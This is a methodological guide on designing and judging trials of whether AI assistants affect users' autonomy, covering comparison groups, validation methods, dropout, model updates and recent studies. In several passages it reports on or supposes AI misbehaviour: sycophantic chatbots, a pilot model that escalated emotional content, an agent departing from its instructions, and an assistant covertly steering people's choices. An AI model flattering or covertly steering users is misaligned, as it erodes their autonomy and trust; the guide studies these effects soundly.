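The main claim can be the one from the section on questionnaires, that people with the assistant felt more autonomous while planning decisions than people with web search. The team might add the behavioural claim that the assistant group's choices better matched the priorities they had recorded beforehand.

"Than people with web search" is an essential part of the claim, because each comparison answers a different question.

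| Comparison | What a difference would show | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No tool and no task | The effect of the AI plus the time spent planning | Whether planning alone would have done as much |
| Web search | The effect of replacing a likely alternative | Which feature of the assistant mattered |
| The same questions on a written form | What conversation adds to reflection | Whether reflection itself helps |
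| Another version of the assistant | The effect of one feature, such as pushiness | Whether either version is better than no AI |
| Current users who stop | What users gain or lose by stopping | What happens to people who start |

The choice of comparison group can change a study's main conclusion. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no support. Two weeks later, the AI group reported 0.33 standard deviations more progress than the group with no support, but only 0.08 more than the questionnaire group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the questionnaire group, readers might have credited the AI with a benefit that a written questionnaire mostly provides. Self-concordance,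 the extent to which goals express a person's own interests and values, was about the same in all three groups.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,400 adults either had 12 conversations about personal problems with one of three versions of an AI or did nothing between the surveys. Differences between the versions are easy to interpret, but a difference from the group that did nothing could come from thinking about one's problems 12 times. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave its comparison group daily word games, which match the routine of using a chatbot but don't prompt the same self-examination. If a study compares an AI with a human adviser, its questions must suit both. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, wrote parallel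 versions of their scales for human and AI partners, though parallel questions may still mean different things when asked about a person and an AI.

Random assignment also takes away participants' choice of tool, which matters when the outcome is autonomy. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests that the same support can work differently when people have chosen it. Both groups in the example trial lose this choice, so the comparison between them is fair, but the result may not apply to people who choose an assistant themselves. Researchers could randomly let some participants pick their tool and compare their scores with those of people assigned the same tool. They would need to account for the differences between people who pick an assistant and people who don't.

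### Choose at least two unlike methods

Two questionnaires can agree because they share the same faults. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a stricter check. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Every score reflects both the trait and the method, and the table helps separate their effects.

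For the trial, the traits could be autonomy and competence. A questionnaire asks about both. The behavioural measure of autonomy is how well a participant's choices fit her recorded priorities, and the behavioural measure of competence is her score on a planning task with correct answers, which she does without any tool. These invented correlations would support the questionnaire:

| | Autonomy, questionnaire | Competence, questionnaire | Autonomy, behaviour | Competence, behaviour |
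|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Competence, questionnaire | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Autonomy, behaviour | **0.50** | 0.15 | (0.70) | |
| Competence, behaviour | 0.18 | **0.48** | 0.25 | (0.75) |
| Satisfaction with the product | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold numbers are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait. Campbell and Fiske's criteria concern the first four rows, and the satisfaction row is an addition for this trial. The bold numbers should be clearly above zero and exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.15 and 0.18). Ideally, they should also exceed those between different traits measured by the same method (0.35 and 0.25). The bold numbers here meet all three criteria. Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to relate to one another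 in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this takes at least three traits, which adding relatedness would provide.

If the questionnaire mostly measured satisfaction with the product, the table would look more like this:

| | Autonomy, questionnaire | Competence, questionnaire | Autonomy, behaviour | Competence, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
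| Competence, questionnaire | 0.78 | (0.85) | | |
| Autonomy, behaviour | **0.10** | 0.12 | (0.70) | |
| Competence, behaviour | 0.11 | **0.12** | 0.25 | (0.75) |
| Satisfaction with the product | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The two questionnaire scores now correlate almost as highly as their reliabilities allow, and both correlate only weakly with behaviour. Mood or a habit of agreeing could explain this, but the satisfaction ratings in the last row make liking the product the likelier explanation. However, people may also like a product because it leaves them free. The pilot with a pushy version of the assistant, proposed in the section on questionnaires, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

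Real tables often look like the bad one. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which schoolchildren's ratings of a classmate's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their courtesy ratings correlated at 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test.

A low number in bold does not always mean the questionnaire is invalid, since people can feel autonomous without following their recorded priorities. It counts against using the questionnaire to show that people's choices were their own, but much less against using it to show how they felt.

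Noise can also spoil the pattern. Suppose autonomy truly correlates at 0.60 across the two methods, and autonomy and competence truly correlate at 0.45 within the questionnaire. If the questionnaires have a reliability of 0.85 and the behavioural score only 0.45, the observed correlations are

$$0.60\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.45} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.45\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.85} \approx 0.38,$$

and the order has reversed. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, avoid this by estimating the correlations between latent variables and testing the differences formally. Their approach needs several items or tasks for every combination of trait and method.

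A second method can detect changes that self-reports miss. In the recent trial *Tailored to you*, people who talked to an AI that remembered earlier sessions did not report disclosing more about themselves than the control group did, but the number of disclosures in their messages rose faster than in the control group's. The trial planned in the AEA RCT Registry's *Human-AI interaction in the workplace* pairs a scale of perceived autonomy with a behavioural measure of motivation, so it could also find a difference between what people report and how they behave.

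### Pilot the items and the assistant

Interviews before the trial show what people think the questions mean. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated AI dependence with constant use, efficiency and delegation. If participants in the example trial think the same way, an item about depending on the assistant will partly measure how often they use it.

Interviews can also expose badly designed items. One in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) reads "I developed negative self-perception and loss of autonomy due to my AI use." Someone who lost autonomy but still thinks well of herself can't answer this accurately. She would also have to work out what caused the change, which people do poorly. A dozen think-aloud interviews would probably reveal both problems.

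The assistant needs a pilot too. Before the main trial in *Tailored to you*, 119 people used the AI for two days. The researchers read the conversations, saw that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content, and changed its instructions in every group. Checking should continue during the trial. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits whether an AI agent in a career reflection trial followed its instructions. People who reflected with the agent ended up less committed to their career plans than people who used a journal. Without an audit, researchers couldn't tell whether such a result came from the agent's design or from its departures from that design.

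### Set the smallest effect that matters

Many trials, including *Tailored to you* and *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), plan for an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. That figure is convenient, but the pilot with the pushy assistant is a better guide to what would matter to a user. If gentle pushing lowers autonomy scores by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, the team could treat smaller effects as unimportant.

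With this threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the main result can lead to four conclusions:

- If the whole interval is beyond 0.2 points in either direction, the assistant had an effect that matters.
- If the whole interval lies between -0.2 and 0.2, any effect is too small to matter.
- If the interval excludes zero but includes 0.2 or -0.2, there is an effect, but it may be trivial.
- If the interval includes both zero and one of the thresholds, the trial has not answered the question.

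Showing that an effect is too small to matter requires a precise trial. Suppose the assistant has no effect, scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and each group has 200 people. The confidence interval then has only about a 41% chance of falling inside the limits for a negligible effect. Adjusting for starting scores that correlate at 0.7 with the final ones raises that chance to about 88%. If a fifth of the participants then drop out, the chance falls to about 76%, even if those who leave are similar to those who stay.

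### Decide beforehand what conflicting results would mean

Felt autonomy and the behavioural measure (again, the fit between choices and recorded priorities) may move in opposite directions. Researchers who first consider this after the trial can nearly always find an explanation that favours their preferred measure. They should therefore write down the possible interpretations before the trial, along with the test that would distinguish between them.

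| Felt autonomy | Behavioural measure | Possible readings | Test to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Choices became more people's own, or the assistant got them to follow an old list without rethinking it | Ask weeks later which priorities and choices they still endorse |
| Up | Down | The assistant steered people unnoticed, or helped them discover better priorities | Show them their old priorities and how the advice leaned, then ask again |
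| Down | Up | People felt pushed to follow their priorities, or began to judge their freedom more strictly | Compare a version that never reminds or urges, and have both groups rate the same vignettes |
| Down | Down | The assistant reduced autonomy, or it was a poor tool that gave bad plans and annoyed people | Compare a less directive version with equally good plans |

The result in the third row is realistic. In Schimpf and colleagues' trial, people who had talked to the AI coach felt more accountable for their goals than people who had filled in the questionnaire. Feeling accountable to a chatbot can get people to act, but in self-determination theory it may count as internal pressure. A trial that measured autonomy by completed plans would record the effect of that pressure as a gain in autonomy.

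*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found a conflict of this kind in a study of attachment. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to versions of one AI model that sought a relationship with them to different degrees. Users of the friendlier versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, but they were not significantly more likely to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI when offered the chance at the end of the study. Goodbyes were most common with moderately friendly versions, but also fairly common with the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, so it is safer to count goodbyes as a sign of attachment only if the study sets a rule in advance for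 telling these motives apart.

Researchers also need to choose the analysis in advance. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices. They reported that people with the more engaging voice became less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, by 0.11 points. But they had adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, and the engaging voice had increased that time from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes a day. The adjustment removes from the estimate any dependence that arises because people use the voice more.

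Fang and colleagues also report that dependence rose by 0.10 with daily use. If that figure is per minute, putting the extra use back changes the result to

$$-0.11 + 0.10 \times (6.16 - 4.35) \approx +0.07.$$

The voice would then appear to increase dependence slightly. In its preregistered questions, listed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the team asked whether the groups would have "different levels" of dependence, which most naturally means the whole difference. The abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* on the MIT Media Lab's website reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

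### Plan for people who leave and models that change

People who dislike an assistant are more likely to quit, which makes the assistant look better. If a share $q$ of a group leaves, the average for everyone who started is

$$\bar{Y} = (1-q)\,\bar{Y}_{\text{stay}} + q\,\bar{Y}_{\text{leave}}.$$

Suppose both groups in the trial would average 3.5 if no one quit, but 40 of the 200 assistant users quit, and those 40 would have averaged 2.9. The remaining 160 average 3.65, so the assistant seems to have raised autonomy by 0.15 points. A larger trial with the same pattern of dropout would show the same false gain with a smaller margin of error.

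Dropout can bias a trial even when equal numbers leave each group, because annoyed people may leave one group and bored people the other. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, reports that early exits were balanced across groups and did not compromise the trial. That balance is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out this bias. The example trial should pay people for the final questionnaire whether or not they still use their tool, and analyse everyone in the group they started in. If some people still drop out, the team can calculate how different they would have to be from the rest to overturn the result.

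The AI may also change during the study. One of the nutrition chatbot's models had to be retrained, and the chatbot temporarily lost access to participants' meal records. Suppose an update halfway through the example trial turns a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.2. The average gain of 0.1 describes neither version. If everyone started on the same day, researchers could not separate the effect of the update from the effect of four weeks' use. Starting people in several waves helps, because the update then reaches them at different stages of use.

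Keeping the same version of the model throughout the study is simpler where possible. Kirk and colleagues used an open-weight model, which no company could update during the study, but it was much smaller than the leading models of the time. A team that needs a commercial assistant should record which version was used in each conversation. Researchers should also monitor what the search group sees, since search engines increasingly put AI-written answers above their links.

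### Two recent trials

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report one of the few randomised trials to use an established autonomy questionnaire. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The groups' autonomy scores did not differ significantly at the end of the break, but two weeks later the 14-day group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher.

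The comparison is suitable for a claim about current users who stop using AI. But giving up any habit for two weeks might make people feel more in charge of their lives. Adding a group that gave up something else, such as online video, would test this. The trial had no behavioural measure of autonomy. Competence rose by the same 0.18, which could mean the scale recorded a general good feeling, although broader well-being did not change significantly. A second method was useful for checking reported AI use. The 14-day group reported using AI less at the follow-up, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

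Dropout is the most serious problem. At the follow-up, 76% of the 14-day group answered, compared with 66% of the one-day group, who had much less money at stake. The 95% confidence interval for the autonomy effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.34 standard deviations. Suppose the missing people in the 14-day group would have scored the same on average as those who answered. If the missing people in the one-day group would have scored just 0.06 standard deviations higher than those who answered, the interval would include zero. If they would have scored about half a standard deviation higher, the estimated effect would be about zero. The result is a good reason to run another trial, but it is weak evidence that AI use reduces autonomy.

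Chi and colleagues studied a narrower question and found much larger effects. They had 470 American adults write a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals themselves, while the rest retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had drawn from their reflection. On a seven-point scale, ownership of the goals averaged 6.22 among people who wrote their own and 4.19 among those who retyped the AI's.

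Ownership, the feeling that something is "mine", is not the same as autonomy, since a person can willingly adopt a goal that someone else suggested. The item closest to felt autonomy is "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want", which Chi and colleagues label importance. It averaged 6.30 for people's own goals and 4.92 for the AI's. People felt that the AI's goals suited them less, but unlike most users of an assistant, they could not edit or reject those goals. Adding a group who received goals written by another person, and who also could not edit or reject them, would show how much of the gap is due to AI and how much to having no say.

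Two weeks later, 73% of those who wrote their own goals said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% in the AI group. This measure is also self-reported, and people may look harder for evidence of progress on goals they like. The study also asked people to recall their goals unprompted, which is a better measure, and the AI group did so less accurately. Chi and colleagues measured ownership before action, and they argue from this order that ownership affects later action. The order rules out the reverse, but a goal that fits a person badly could lower both.

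About 29% of participants did not return, in similar proportions from each group, but the result is robust to this dropout. Even if only 40% of the dropouts who wrote their own goals had acted on two or more goals, nearly all the dropouts in the AI group would have had to do so to eliminate the difference between the groups. The trial is good evidence that people feel less attached to goals an AI imposes on them, but much weaker evidence about people who write goals together with an AI.

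### Questions for judging a published claim

1. Does "autonomy" in the conclusion mean the same as in the items or behaviour that the researchers measured?
2. What did the comparison group do, and would a written form or a search engine have had the same effect?
3. Did a second, unlike method agree, and did the autonomy score differ from scores for competence and satisfaction?
4. Could the items have the same meaning for both groups, and did anyone interview users to find out?
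5. Could the assistant have changed what people want without their noticing, and would the study have detected it?
6. Did the researchers choose the main outcome, the smallest effect that matters and the reading of conflicting results before they saw the data?
7. Who left the study, and how different would they have to be to overturn the result?
8. Which version of the AI did people use, for how long, and is it still the one that the claim is about?
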